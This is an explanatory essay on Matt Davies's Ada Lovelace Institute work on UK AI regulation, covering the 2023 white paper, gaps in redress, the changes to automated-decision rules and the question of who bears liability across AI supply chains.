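# Matt Davies on UK AI regulation and liability at the Ada Lovelace Institute

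## Matt Davies's work and the UK government's approach to AI

Matt Davies is a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute who has written since 2023 about how the UK should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The institute is an independent research body based in London and Brussels. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 and still funds it. In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and did not propose a general AI law. Davies wrote the institute's report on those plans four months later. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 2024, but the UK still regulates AI broadly as the white paper set out, so many of Davies's 2023 objections still apply.

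Davies came to AI policy from the Labour Party, where they were a political adviser to members of the Shadow Cabinet and a researcher for Chi Onwurah MP, then the shadow science minister. Before joining Ada, they held a senior policy post at the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on access to data. They led projects there on data for climate action and new approaches to policymaking, according to the IAPP's speaker biography, *Matt Davies*. Their first post at Ada was UK Public Policy Lead, in which they led the institute's efforts to influence how the UK governs data and AI. By December 2024 they were its Economic and Social Policy Lead, with a wider brief that covered how public policy, services and institutions might have to change once AI is in common use. Alongside this job they study for a research degree in the politics of technology at the London School of Economics, where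 their subject is the political philosophy of AI and similar technologies that depend on data.

The central text is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Press reports often credit it jointly to Davies and Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, but in the acknowledgements the institute names Davies as the author, "with substantive contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve". Davies wrote the report in the first person plural, and the institute takes sole responsibility for the contents. Its 18 recommendations are therefore best read as the institute's positions in Davies's words, and the report does not distinguish Davies's private opinions from them.

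Davies drew on two roundtables, legal analysis that the institute commissioned from the law firm AWO, and a national survey that it ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The roundtable guests included DeepMind, Hugging Face, the Trades Union Congress and the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator). In the survey, 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. When asked who should make sure that AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. These answers show support for rules of some kind, but not whether people would prefer the government's scheme or a general AI law, the point on which experts disagree.

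Davies returned to regulation in *New rules?* (October 2024), written with Julia Smakman, on what AI policy can learn from the governance of other high-tech sectors. Most of Davies's other work since early 2024 is about ownership and public money, starting with *A Lost Decade?* (March 2024), on the UK's industrial approach to AI, for the AI Now Institute in the United States, and *The role of public compute* (April 2024), with Eleanor Shearer and Mathew Lawrence. Public compute is computing power that governments pay for and open to chosen groups. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, November 2024) surveys such schemes, and a full report, *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, February 2025), followed. A shorter piece, *AI in the public sector: white heat or hot air?*, covers what the new government should want from AI in public services. *Code Dependency* (Shearer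 and Davies, 2026), a more openly political article in the journal *Renewal*, criticises Labour's plans for AI as too deferential to the largest technology companies. The journal's website dates it June 2026, but the two clearly wrote it in early 2025, when Labour's plans were new.

### The March 2023 white paper

The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, built on an older preference for relying on existing rules. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace this preference to the years after 2016, when parliamentary committees worried about bias in AI systems but thought existing rules would do for the time being. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government kept to this approach but admitted that regulators might contradict one another and that firms might face the same burden twice where regulators' remits overlapped. Ministers promised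 to consider whether AI needed rules that cut across sectors. In a policy paper of July 2022 and then in the white paper, they chose to keep the existing regulators and give them all the same aims.

Those aims are the five AI principles, which the government modelled loosely on a set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

- safety, which takes in security and robustness
- transparency, including how far a system's workings can be explained, to the degree that suits the setting
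- fairness
- accountability, backed by proper governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right

The principles are instructions to regulators about what results to seek, and do not bind companies directly. Each regulator interprets them for its own field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would decide what counts as fair when a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would decide what counts as safe in its own area. Each regulator could then act on its interpretation using its existing rules and powers.

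Ministers chose not to write the principles into statute, at least at first, so a regulator that ignored them would break no law. The government said it would consider adding a "duty to have regard" later, which would oblige regulators to take the principles into account but not to achieve them. According to the Institute for Government's autumn 2023 explainer, *Artificial intelligence*, the government reasoned that a non-statutory start would get the principles into use quickly and consistently, and that ministers could strengthen regulators' mandates once Parliament had time.

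The remaining element was a set of central functions, carried out by teams inside government to support the regulators. These teams were to check whether the framework was working, monitor AI risks across the economy, and look ahead for new technologies and for gaps that no regulator covered. They would also support testbeds and "sandboxes" in which firms try out products, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones. They would not replace any regulator or form a new one. The Institute for Government doubted whether they would become a unit with enough skill and authority to coordinate the rest. Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology trade association, backed the white paper before a Lords committee in October 2023, but pointed out that the UK has some 95 regulators, a number of which had not yet thought about AI. Her members wanted the central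 function to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament.

The European Union, by contrast, passed a single law, the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses and applies lighter ones to the rest. Britain has no equivalent law, so firms there rely on the general law and, if they have a regulator, on its interpretation of the principles.

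Much of Davies's argument relies on the distinction between rules that apply before harm occurs (ex ante) and remedies that apply afterwards (ex post). An ex ante rule might require a firm to assess a system before using it on the public, while ex post remedies let a customer complain, get a decision changed or win compensation. People have both kinds of protection in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority can build the AI principles into rules that firms must already follow, and a customer who loses out can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. In the 2023 report Davies accepts that the white paper could plausibly work in sectors like finance, but few sectors resemble it.

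Davies agrees with most of the case for the sector-led approach, which is a good one. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the Lords that the risks of using a language model to write poetry are very different from the risks of using one to recommend medical treatment, so the regulator who knows the setting is often best placed to write the rules. Davies ends the report with the hope that Britain's model, built on context and institutions, might serve as a template for other countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed something similar in 2021, with common rules for regulators to apply and central functions to help them. Davies even credits ministers with adopting the institute's idea of "domain-neutral statutory rules", which is too generous, since Davies explains a few pages later that the principles would have no statutory force.

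Davies disagrees with the government about whether its approach has the conditions it needs to succeed. He and his colleagues judge the plan on three tests (coverage of the whole economy, capable regulators and speed) and find that it falls short on each. They criticise its execution more than its principle. But if the approach works only with new legal duties, new powers and much more money, it loses much of its appeal as a quick, light alternative to legislation, which ministers could reasonably have disliked.

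### Evidence to parliaments

Davies has influenced Westminster mostly through colleagues. The main parliamentary examination of the white paper was the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry on the governance of AI, which ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), lists the inquiry's witnesses and written submissions to July 2023, and Davies is in neither list. The institute submitted written evidence under its own name, and Birtwistle answered questions on 24 May 2023. The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcripts* page lists three later transcripts, from October to December 2023. The witnesses on 8 November were Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, and the senior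 civil servant Emran Mian, according to the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) transcript.

The MPs reached conclusions close to Davies's. They called the sectoral approach a sensible starting point, given how long new bodies take to set up, but asked the government to review whether regulators needed new powers. They also urged a short AI bill that would at least require regulators to pay due regard to the principles, a duty similar to one Davies had recommended. The report should not be credited for this, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's accompanying briefing, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), came out on 18 July 2023, and the committee agreed its own text the next day. The institute's earlier evidence may have contributed, along with that of about a hundred other organisations and individuals.

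The committee also warned that if ministers missed the coming session of Parliament, an election would delay any new law until late 2025 at the earliest, nearly three years after the white paper. Legislation has taken longer than that. Labour promised in 2024 to legislate on the most advanced models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had not yet done so. In a Lords debate of 4 June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a peer was still asking the government to put a set of AI principles "on a statutory footing", and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute in support.

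Other colleagues also spoke for the institute. Fran Bennett, then its interim director, gave evidence on the white paper on 13 June 2023 to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers; the Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records the meeting. Birtwistle gave evidence that October to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, and of the colleagues' testimony, this reflects Davies's work most clearly. Birtwistle said that regulating AI close to the point of use has many advantages but requires well-resourced regulators, coverage of every area where AI matters and good coordination, and that the institute's research from that summer strongly indicated these conditions were missing. When Lord Kamall quoted the institute's written evidence that the government had set itself a harder task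 than legislators abroad, Birtwistle replied that the comparison was with the EU. Birtwistle represented the institute again in October 2025, before the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) inquiry.

Davies testified in their own name in Cardiff on 5 December 2024, alongside two Cardiff University professors, at a one-day inquiry into AI and the Welsh economy held by the *Economy, Trade, and Rural Affairs Committee* (2024) of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. Davies saw possible gains in productivity but cautioned that many published estimates of savings rest on flawed methods and give little information about particular uses. On regulation, they repeated the 2023 position almost unchanged. They said there was "a lot of sense" in regulating sector by sector, and that the medicines regulator had done serious work on AI but education had very little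 oversight. They also said that regulators everywhere needed more resources and more power to demand information from companies. Davies suggested that the Welsh Government take the lead in keeping public records of the algorithms that officials use, under a transparency standard it had already signed up to, and press the UK government for a fuller framework.

Luke Fletcher, a committee member, said that public trust in the water and energy regulators was at an all-time low, so a promise of stronger regulators might not reassure anyone about AI. The 2023 report barely addresses this problem. Alun Preece, one of the professors, thought the remedy was education about what AI can and cannot do. Davies conceded that regulation could not be the only answer, and said the institute's surveys showed that people want strong independent regulators but also want a say in how AI systems affect them. Davies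 added that the rights that ought to give people that say are costly and slow to use.

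## Gaps in legal protection and in redress for AI harms

The complaint that rights are costly and slow to use goes back to the 2023 report, which assessed the government's plan on coverage, capability and urgency. Coverage means whether the AI principles would apply across the whole economy. Capability means whether regulators, and the unions, charities and auditors around them, have the powers and money to make the principles work. Urgency was a concern because ministers did not expect a first version of their framework until mid-2024, by which time companies would have built new and risky models into everyday products.

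The 18 recommendations follow the same division:

- **Coverage (1 to 5):** rethink the data protection bill then before Parliament, review people's rights under data protection and equality law, publish a single statement of those rights, explore an AI ombudsman, and say who will apply the principles where no regulator does.
- **Capability (6 to 12):** give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, common powers and more money, clarify liability, give civil society groups funds and a formal role, and support technical standards.
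- **Urgency (13 to 18):** legislate on foundation models, review how existing law applies to them, run pilot projects to track AI development, make developers report to government, broaden the AI Safety Summit and consider public investment in AI.

Several of these ask ministers only to "explore", "review" or "consider" something, so a government could accept them without changing much.

### Sectors without a responsible regulator

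The white paper's principles could protect people only where a regulator had responsibility for the field and the means to act, as in finance and pharmaceuticals. Davies argues that many other fields have no such regulator, because Britain built its regulators around older risks, and they cover few of the fields where AI is now most likely to hurt people.

Recruitment is the clearest case, as no regulator monitors it comprehensively, even within regulated industries. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how a bank lends, but mostly not how it sifts job applications. Various bodies oversee policing and education unevenly. Most of retail has no direct regulator, and central government departments often have none when they administer benefits or look for tax fraud. The Ada Lovelace Institute found it unclear who, if anyone, would apply the principles in all these fields.

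General law still applies there. Data protection law and the Equality Act 2010 bind employers, shops and government departments, and public bodies have further duties under human rights and administrative law. Davies's claim is therefore mostly about enforcement, which falls to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). AWO, the law firm the institute commissioned, thought it unrealistic to expect the two regulators to protect people reliably, because they lacked powers, resources and information. AWO added that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have". More legislation would not make them use their existing powers, and Davies gives this problem little attention.

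When the report came out, Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, said, "Something merely being technically unlawful does not provide effective protection" (quoted in PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy*).

The ICO has since become more active in recruitment, which somewhat weakens the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 report. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the ICO found that many employers rely on legal grounds for using candidates' data that are unlikely to be appropriate. It planned to write to organisations likely to be making automated decisions, and signalled that it would take enforcement action where employers fail to respect candidates' rights. The letters and enforcement were still only plans in April 2026, and they concern breaches of candidates' data rights, which are a small part of what can go wrong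 in hiring.

### AWO's three scenarios

AWO tested the government's plan on three hypothetical cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm: a system that manages shifts in a workplace, a system that analyses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) in a mortgage application, and a chatbot that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to advise people applying for benefits. AWO asked the same five questions about each case. It assumed that ministers had implemented the white paper and that Parliament had passed the data protection bill as it then stood.

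| Question | Shift management | Biometric mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements to consider in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
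| Can the person enforce that right in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

Suppose the shift system starts giving one worker fewer and worse hours. Data protection and equality law place some limits on the employer, but neither fundamentally prevents it from using the tool. If the system discriminates, the worker can go to an employment tribunal, but only if the claim is based on a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Employment law may help a worker who loses the job, if they have the right legal status, which many casual workers lack. For a breach of data protection law, the worker has to bring a civil claim in the courts. None of these routes helps a worker whose conditions simply get worse.

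The mortgage applicant is better protected than the worker, who has no sector rulebook, dedicated enforcer or free ombudsman service. FCA rules apply on top of the general law, and AWO thought that together they might not allow the lender to use the tool as described. The FCA oversees a single sector and has strong enforcement powers, and consumer bodies can use "super-complaints" to alert it to problems that affect many customers. If the harm still happens, the FCA's rules give the applicant an extra ground for complaint, which the applicant can take to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

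But the mortgage applicant is unlikely to find out about the harm, because the algorithm's workings are opaque even to someone who uses every transparency right in data protection law. A free ombudsman is little help to an applicant who does not know that a voice recording led to the refusal. The benefits claimant's position is also more mixed than the report's text suggests. The claimant's larger problem is that nobody is likely to stop the harm beforehand, and AWO rated prevention worst in this scenario. But it rated redress practical, since a claimant can complain to the DWP and then to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, although the department's scheme may not cover all the resulting losses. Only the employment scenario fully supports the claim that people in poorly regulated fields lack a usable remedy.

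Public ignorance of these systems makes both problems worse. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 93% of respondents had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, pointed out in its *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) that people who do not know AI is involved cannot consider contesting its use. It wanted public authorities to notify people when AI makes or supports decisions about them, and wanted a legal requirement for those authorities to record their systems publicly.

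Three hypothetical cases can show that a gap exists. If the government holds that existing law is adequate, one realistic case of a person harmed without a workable remedy is a good reply, and going through it step by step shows where protection ends. The cases cannot show how often the harm happens, how many people it affects, or whether protection is generally worse in employment than in finance, since each sector has only one scenario and the scenarios involve different technologies. The ratings are lawyers' judgements about a legal position that never quite came about, because the data protection bill did not pass.

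AWO used the method again in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, a study for the campaign group Connected by Data of three hypothetical cases in which people are harmed by decisions that rest on non-personal data. It then analysed four scenarios involving AI assistants for the Ada Lovelace Institute and found significant gaps in all of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*. The institute concluded that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" from such harms, as reported in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The results are consistent, but they all come from one firm using one method, so they extend the 2023 analysis to new cases more than they confirm it. Records of real complaints would be better evidence, but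 hardly anyone can collect them.

### The AI ombudsman and the backstop regulator

Davies proposed piloting an AI ombudsman for people in sectors with no formal way to settle a dispute. The ombudsman would help people resolve complaints, refer those it could not resolve to the right regulator, and tell government what kinds of harm people were reporting. Davies noted that businesses were going to get a joint advice service from several regulators and a sandbox for testing products, while people harmed by AI would get nothing comparable. An ombudsman would give them one place to go, whether they had a problem as citizens, consumers or workers.

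Davies also wanted the ombudsman to have "a mandate to represent the individual", unlike regulators, who must balance different interests. This does not fit well with the model of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which judges disputes between customers and firms impartially. A body that took the complainant's side would be more like a legal advice centre. It might be very useful, but it could hardly also decide the case.

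Davies called the pilot "a relatively modest investment" but gave no figure, and the cost of a permanent scheme would depend on a caseload that nobody has estimated. Financial firms fund their own ombudsman through levies and case fees. Retailers and recruiters have no such arrangement, so taxpayers would probably have to pay, at least at first. A pilot confined to recruitment would be a cheap way to learn how many people complain.

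A new ombudsman could also overlap with existing ones, since AWO's mortgage applicant and benefits claimant each have one already. Davies accepts that it would have to work closely with them. Ministers could avoid most of the overlap by limiting the new ombudsman to sectors that have none, but people would then lose the single point of contact, which was one of its main attractions.

A more serious objection is that the AI ombudsman might have weak powers. Davies does not say whether its decisions would bind companies, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's do once the customer accepts them, or would only be recommendations, like the Parliamentary Ombudsman's. The ombudsman would also need a standard for judging complaints. The worker with deteriorating conditions often has no legal claim, so an ombudsman that applied only existing law could not help in those cases. It might use the AI principles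 instead, but companies would have little reason to accept its rulings while the principles had no legal force. Even a weak ombudsman would still produce evidence about harm, which is probably the best argument for a pilot.

An ombudsman acts after harm has occurred. To help prevent harm, Davies suggested that government could widen the remits of existing regulators or create a "backstop regulator", linked to the ombudsman, to enforce the AI principles where nobody else did. The report discusses the backstop regulator in one sentence. It would have to cover everything from shops to police forces, though Davies criticises the ICO and EHRC for having remits too broad for their resources. It would also resemble the new AI regulator that the government had declined to create in its white paper. The idea of a new regulator has since gained support, including from the Joint Committee on Human Rights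 in September 2026.

### Data protection and automated decisions

While Davies was asking for new protections, ministers were trying to loosen Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept when it left the EU. As it stood in 2023, Article 22 prohibited organisations from making solely automated decisions about people if the decisions had "legal or similarly significant" effects, such as refusing someone a loan or a job. It allowed exceptions, such as when the person gave explicit consent, and did not apply if a human was meaningfully involved.

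The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have lifted the prohibition for many kinds of decision. Organisations would instead have needed safeguards, such as a way for the person to contest the result. Most duties to document and account for the use of personal data would have applied only in "high-risk" cases, and the ICO would have found it harder to issue guidance independently of ministers.

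Davies called these changes "a serious misstep" because they weakened law that the white paper relied on. Ministers had left AI to existing law, and data protection was a large part of that law in fields like recruitment and retail. Replacing a prohibition with a right to contest also moved protection from before the harm to after it. The organisation would no longer have to show that it was allowed to use the system at all. Instead, the person affected would have to notice the problem and object, which AWO had found people poorly placed to do.

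The old Article 22 was a narrow protection, however. It did not cover the many systems that advise a human decision-maker, and probably would not have covered AWO's benefits chatbot, which only gives advice. Davies admits that the existing safeguards might be insufficient and that regulators seldom enforced such rules proactively. "Serious misstep" is therefore a fair criticism of the direction of policy, but the report gives no evidence of how many people the prohibition had protected.

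The bill fell in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak called a general election before the House of Lords had finished with it. Labour then introduced its own data bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the main restriction now covers only significant decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, which is sensitive information such as health, ethnicity, or biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make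 their case, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

Under these rules, AWO's worker is worse off than before, at least if the shift system runs without human involvement and uses no sensitive data. The mortgage applicant may keep the stricter protection, depending on how the lender uses the biometric data. The new Act only partly follows Davies's recommendation to rethink the earlier bill. It brings back the looser rules on automated decisions almost unchanged but omits the cuts to accountability duties, the example Davies had singled out. According to Kingsley Napley, employers must still assess the risks to people's data before automating hiring decisions.

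Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* summarises the government's aims for the Act as promoting innovation and economic growth and making things easier for organisations while still protecting individuals. This is reasonable where an automated decision is quick, accurate and easy to correct. Critics think the balance is wrong. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told MPs and peers in November 2025 that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". That is too strong, given the safeguards that remain, but those safeguards protect only people who use them.

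Further reform may follow. On 15 July 2026, five months after the new rules took effect, the UK Government opened a consultation, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026). Ministers wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 economy, and feared that uncertainty about how data protection law applied to AI was discouraging adoption. Some organisations had told them they did not know what legal basis they had for using personal data on a large scale, or who was responsible for it when several firms handled it in turn. Ministers also said that public trust depends on effective protection, and asked for evidence on whether the safeguards for automated decisions work, what counts as meaningful human involvement and what happens when people contest a decision.

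Privacy International objected in its September reply, *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, that the 2025 Act had shifted the burden from the organisations that control data to the people whose data they use. Davies had made much the same objection to the earlier bill. By the time the consultation closed on 9 September, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In its *Regulatory Outlook*, Osborne Clarke considered it unclear whether the new government would take the work further.

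### Political reaction and public opinion

The 2023 report won support from both main parties. Alex Davies-Jones, then a Labour shadow minister, accused the government of "talking a good game" on AI while doing little to protect people, and called for urgent regulation. Robert Buckland, a former Conservative justice secretary, welcomed the report. He worried that in a judicial review, where a court examines how a minister or official reached a decision, the court would have little to examine if a machine had made the decision and nobody could explain it. A government spokesperson told PoliticsHome that the white paper's approach was "proportionate and adaptable" and that ministers would intervene further where they thought the risks required it. Labour relaxed the rules on automated decisions two years later, despite having supported regulation in opposition.

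Public support for regulation has since grown. The 2023 report cited a finding that 62% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. That figure came from *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain that the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran in November 2022. When the two institutes surveyed 3,513 people in October and November 2024, the figure was 72%. The share who wanted procedures for appealing against AI decisions rose from 59% to 65%. Concern about the use of AI to assess benefit claims rose from 44% to 59%, even though few people had heard of this use.

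Modhvadia notes in *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation of the data, that the first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK. Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population, so its inclusion could explain at most about one point of the ten-point rise. The arrival of ChatGPT between the surveys is a likelier cause, though the figures alone cannot establish it.

In the 2024 survey, 88% of respondents thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported that 89% supported independent regulation of AI in later polling by the institute. Ministers who want faster adoption have said that it depends on public trust.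 If it does, a ten-point rise in the demand for rules is a problem for their policy. They could reply that people readily favour protection when a question doesn't mention drawbacks, such as a slower service or a more expensive loan.

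## Liability for AI harms and the powers of regulators

Anyone seeking compensation for a harm has to know whom to claim from. With AI this is often unclear, because several firms usually share the work of building and running a system. Davies feared that the firms with the least control over a system would end up paying when it failed.

Recommendation 8 of the 2023 report asks the government to clarify the law on AI liability. It is three short paragraphs long and cites no sources. The argument runs as follows:

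1. Liability should fall on whoever in the AI supply chain is best placed to reduce a given risk, because this gives them a reason to reduce it.
2. Firms could in theory arrange this by contract, but market power may push the risk onto smaller firms and users at the end of the chain.
3. British firms tend to be at that end. They are stronger at building services on AI and helping others use it than at developing models.
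4. Legislation may therefore be needed to clarify who is liable, and perhaps to move liability from one party to another.

The conclusion is tentative. The Ada Lovelace Institute is firmer in the executive summary, where it wants liability "distributed proportionately along AI value chains", but the report does not define "proportionately".

Davies also does not choose between fault-based and strict liability. Fault-based liability requires the claimant to show that the defendant was careless, while strict liability requires only that a defective product caused the harm. The choice matters a great deal for AI because outsiders can rarely see how carefully a company tested its model, so claimants might be unable to prove carelessness even if Parliament made the law clear.

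### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose a care home with 30 employees rents a hiring tool from a British software company, which built it on an American developer's foundation model. The model marks down CVs with career breaks, so the tool rejects more women than men. A rejected applicant wins £15,000 from the care home at an employment tribunal, because the care home decided whom to interview. Its contract limits what it can recover from the software company to a year's fees, or £2,000, so it bears the other £13,000. If 500 customers have the same problem, the software company owes them £1 million in total, and under the American developer's terms it can recover none of that from the developer, even though the developer could have corrected the model for everyone.

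This is the outcome Davies feared, but the example also shows how hard it is to say who was "best placed". The developer could have corrected the model, the software company could have tested the tool on realistic CVs, and the care home could have noticed that its shortlists included few women. Economists who study law often suggest placing liability on the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply, but a court or Parliament would first have to identify that party. Davies concedes elsewhere in the report that this is "a challenge" with foundation models.

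Witnesses to the Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed the same problem in October 2025 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton thought responsibility could be assigned at each stage, from training to procurement, but said this was not happening. Kevin Fong, an anaesthetist and broadcaster, said doctors accept responsibility for machines that interpret heart traces because their training teaches them how the technology works and where it fails. He was unsure how to apportion responsibility when a doctor relies on an AI system that cannot explain its answer. The care home is in a weaker position than the doctor because it has no training in the technology.

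### What English law already provides

The fullest account of the current law came in July 2026 from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, set out for the taskforce how English courts would probably treat harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The statement does not bind courts, but judges and lawyers have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

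The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Part of its job is to promote the use of English law (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), so it had some reason to find that law adequate.

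Contracts between businesses usually settle who pays. Where they do not, a claimant can sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If a chatbot gives false information, the taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in its design, testing and deployment rather than in the false answer itself, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Pinsent Masons noted that AI's opacity can make it hard to tell why an outcome occurred, so claimants may need expert evidence on causation. Experts are expensive, so a care home that has lost £13,000 would probably not hire one.

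The care home would have other difficulties in suing the American developer. It has no contract with the developer, and English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The taskforce also thought it might be difficult to show that a developer could have foreseen a particular use of a foundation model, since these models have so many uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* therefore concludes that, unless a contract provides otherwise, liability for negligence is more likely to fall on application developers and deployers. The firm calls them the "squeezed middle", because an application developer may be unable to recover from its supplier what it owes its customers.

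Strict liability would not help the care home either. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. Neither a lost job opportunity nor a tribunal award falls into these categories.

The taskforce's statement therefore provides some of the clarification that Davies wanted, without legislation. It does not rebut the case for moving liability, because the taskforce asked whether English law could provide an answer. Davies's question was whether that answer would place liability on the right party, and the taskforce's analysis suggests that it often will not. Courts have also decided few such cases. In an earlier note on the draft, Mishcon de Reya reported that the taskforce acknowledged a "perception of legal uncertainty", which could discourage firms from adopting AI.

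### Who bears the risk in practice

Lawyers who advise on AI contracts mostly confirm that risk moves down the supply chain. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that customers often bear the risk of what AI agents do, because many firms still buy agents under contracts written for ordinary software. EM Law (2026) describes clauses in which suppliers refuse to guarantee that a system is free of errors and make customers solely responsible for checking its output. *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*, an academic study of model providers' terms, notes that application makers often pass those terms on to their own users. However, law firms have an interest in finding problems that better contracts would solve, and none of these sources shows what share of contracts are one-sided.

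The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 already limits such clauses. It requires many exclusions of liability between businesses to be reasonable, and courts can consider the two sides' bargaining strength when they apply the test. Taylor Wessing's *AI liability* (2025) describes a "significant risk" for suppliers that rely on exclusions. The care home might therefore get the £2,000 cap struck out, but it would have to sue to find out. The software company might have no such argument against the American developer if foreign law governs their contract.

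The claim that British firms cluster downstream is also plausible, though Davies gives no figures for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. This strengthens the economic case for moving liability to developers, since foreign companies would bear most of the cost, but it also makes the change harder to enforce. A foreign developer could raise its prices for British customers or withhold a product. A firm that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, may have no supplier it can realistically sue.

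The EU has extended strict product liability to software and AI, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, but it abandoned a separate directive on AI liability. According to Mozilla (2025), abandoning the directive leaves businesses and consumers with different rules in 27 member states.

### Parliament and the government

Birtwistle, speaking for the institute at the October 2025 hearing, said that AI was regulated in the UK, "but only incidentally and not well". Outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules applied to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying it. Birtwistle warned that a bias in a large model would spread to every product built on it, and that the firms using those products would not be able to audit the model. Birtwistle wanted obligations on firms further up the supply chain and thought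 Parliament would "probably need to tweak the liability rules" to give firms a reason to manage risks once a product was in use. "Tweak" is milder than Davies's "redistributing", and Birtwistle did not specify the change. The institute planned to publish a report on liability that November.

The cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It heard from technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. The committee found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. It concluded that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm, which is very nearly Davies's argument.

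The committee's main remedy is different, and I think better suited to the problem.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls on Parliament to require everyone in the supply chain to take care before harm occurs, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. In the hiring example, the developer would have to test its model for bias, the software company would have to test the tool on job applications, and the care home would have to check its shortlists. Parliament would not need to decide which of them was best placed to prevent harm. A firm that skipped a required check would also be easier to sue, since the claimant could cite the missing check as evidence of carelessness.

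*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was one of 20 recommendations. Others included a dedicated AI bill and an independent regulator that could take systems off the market. Then, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and suggested that developers might need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

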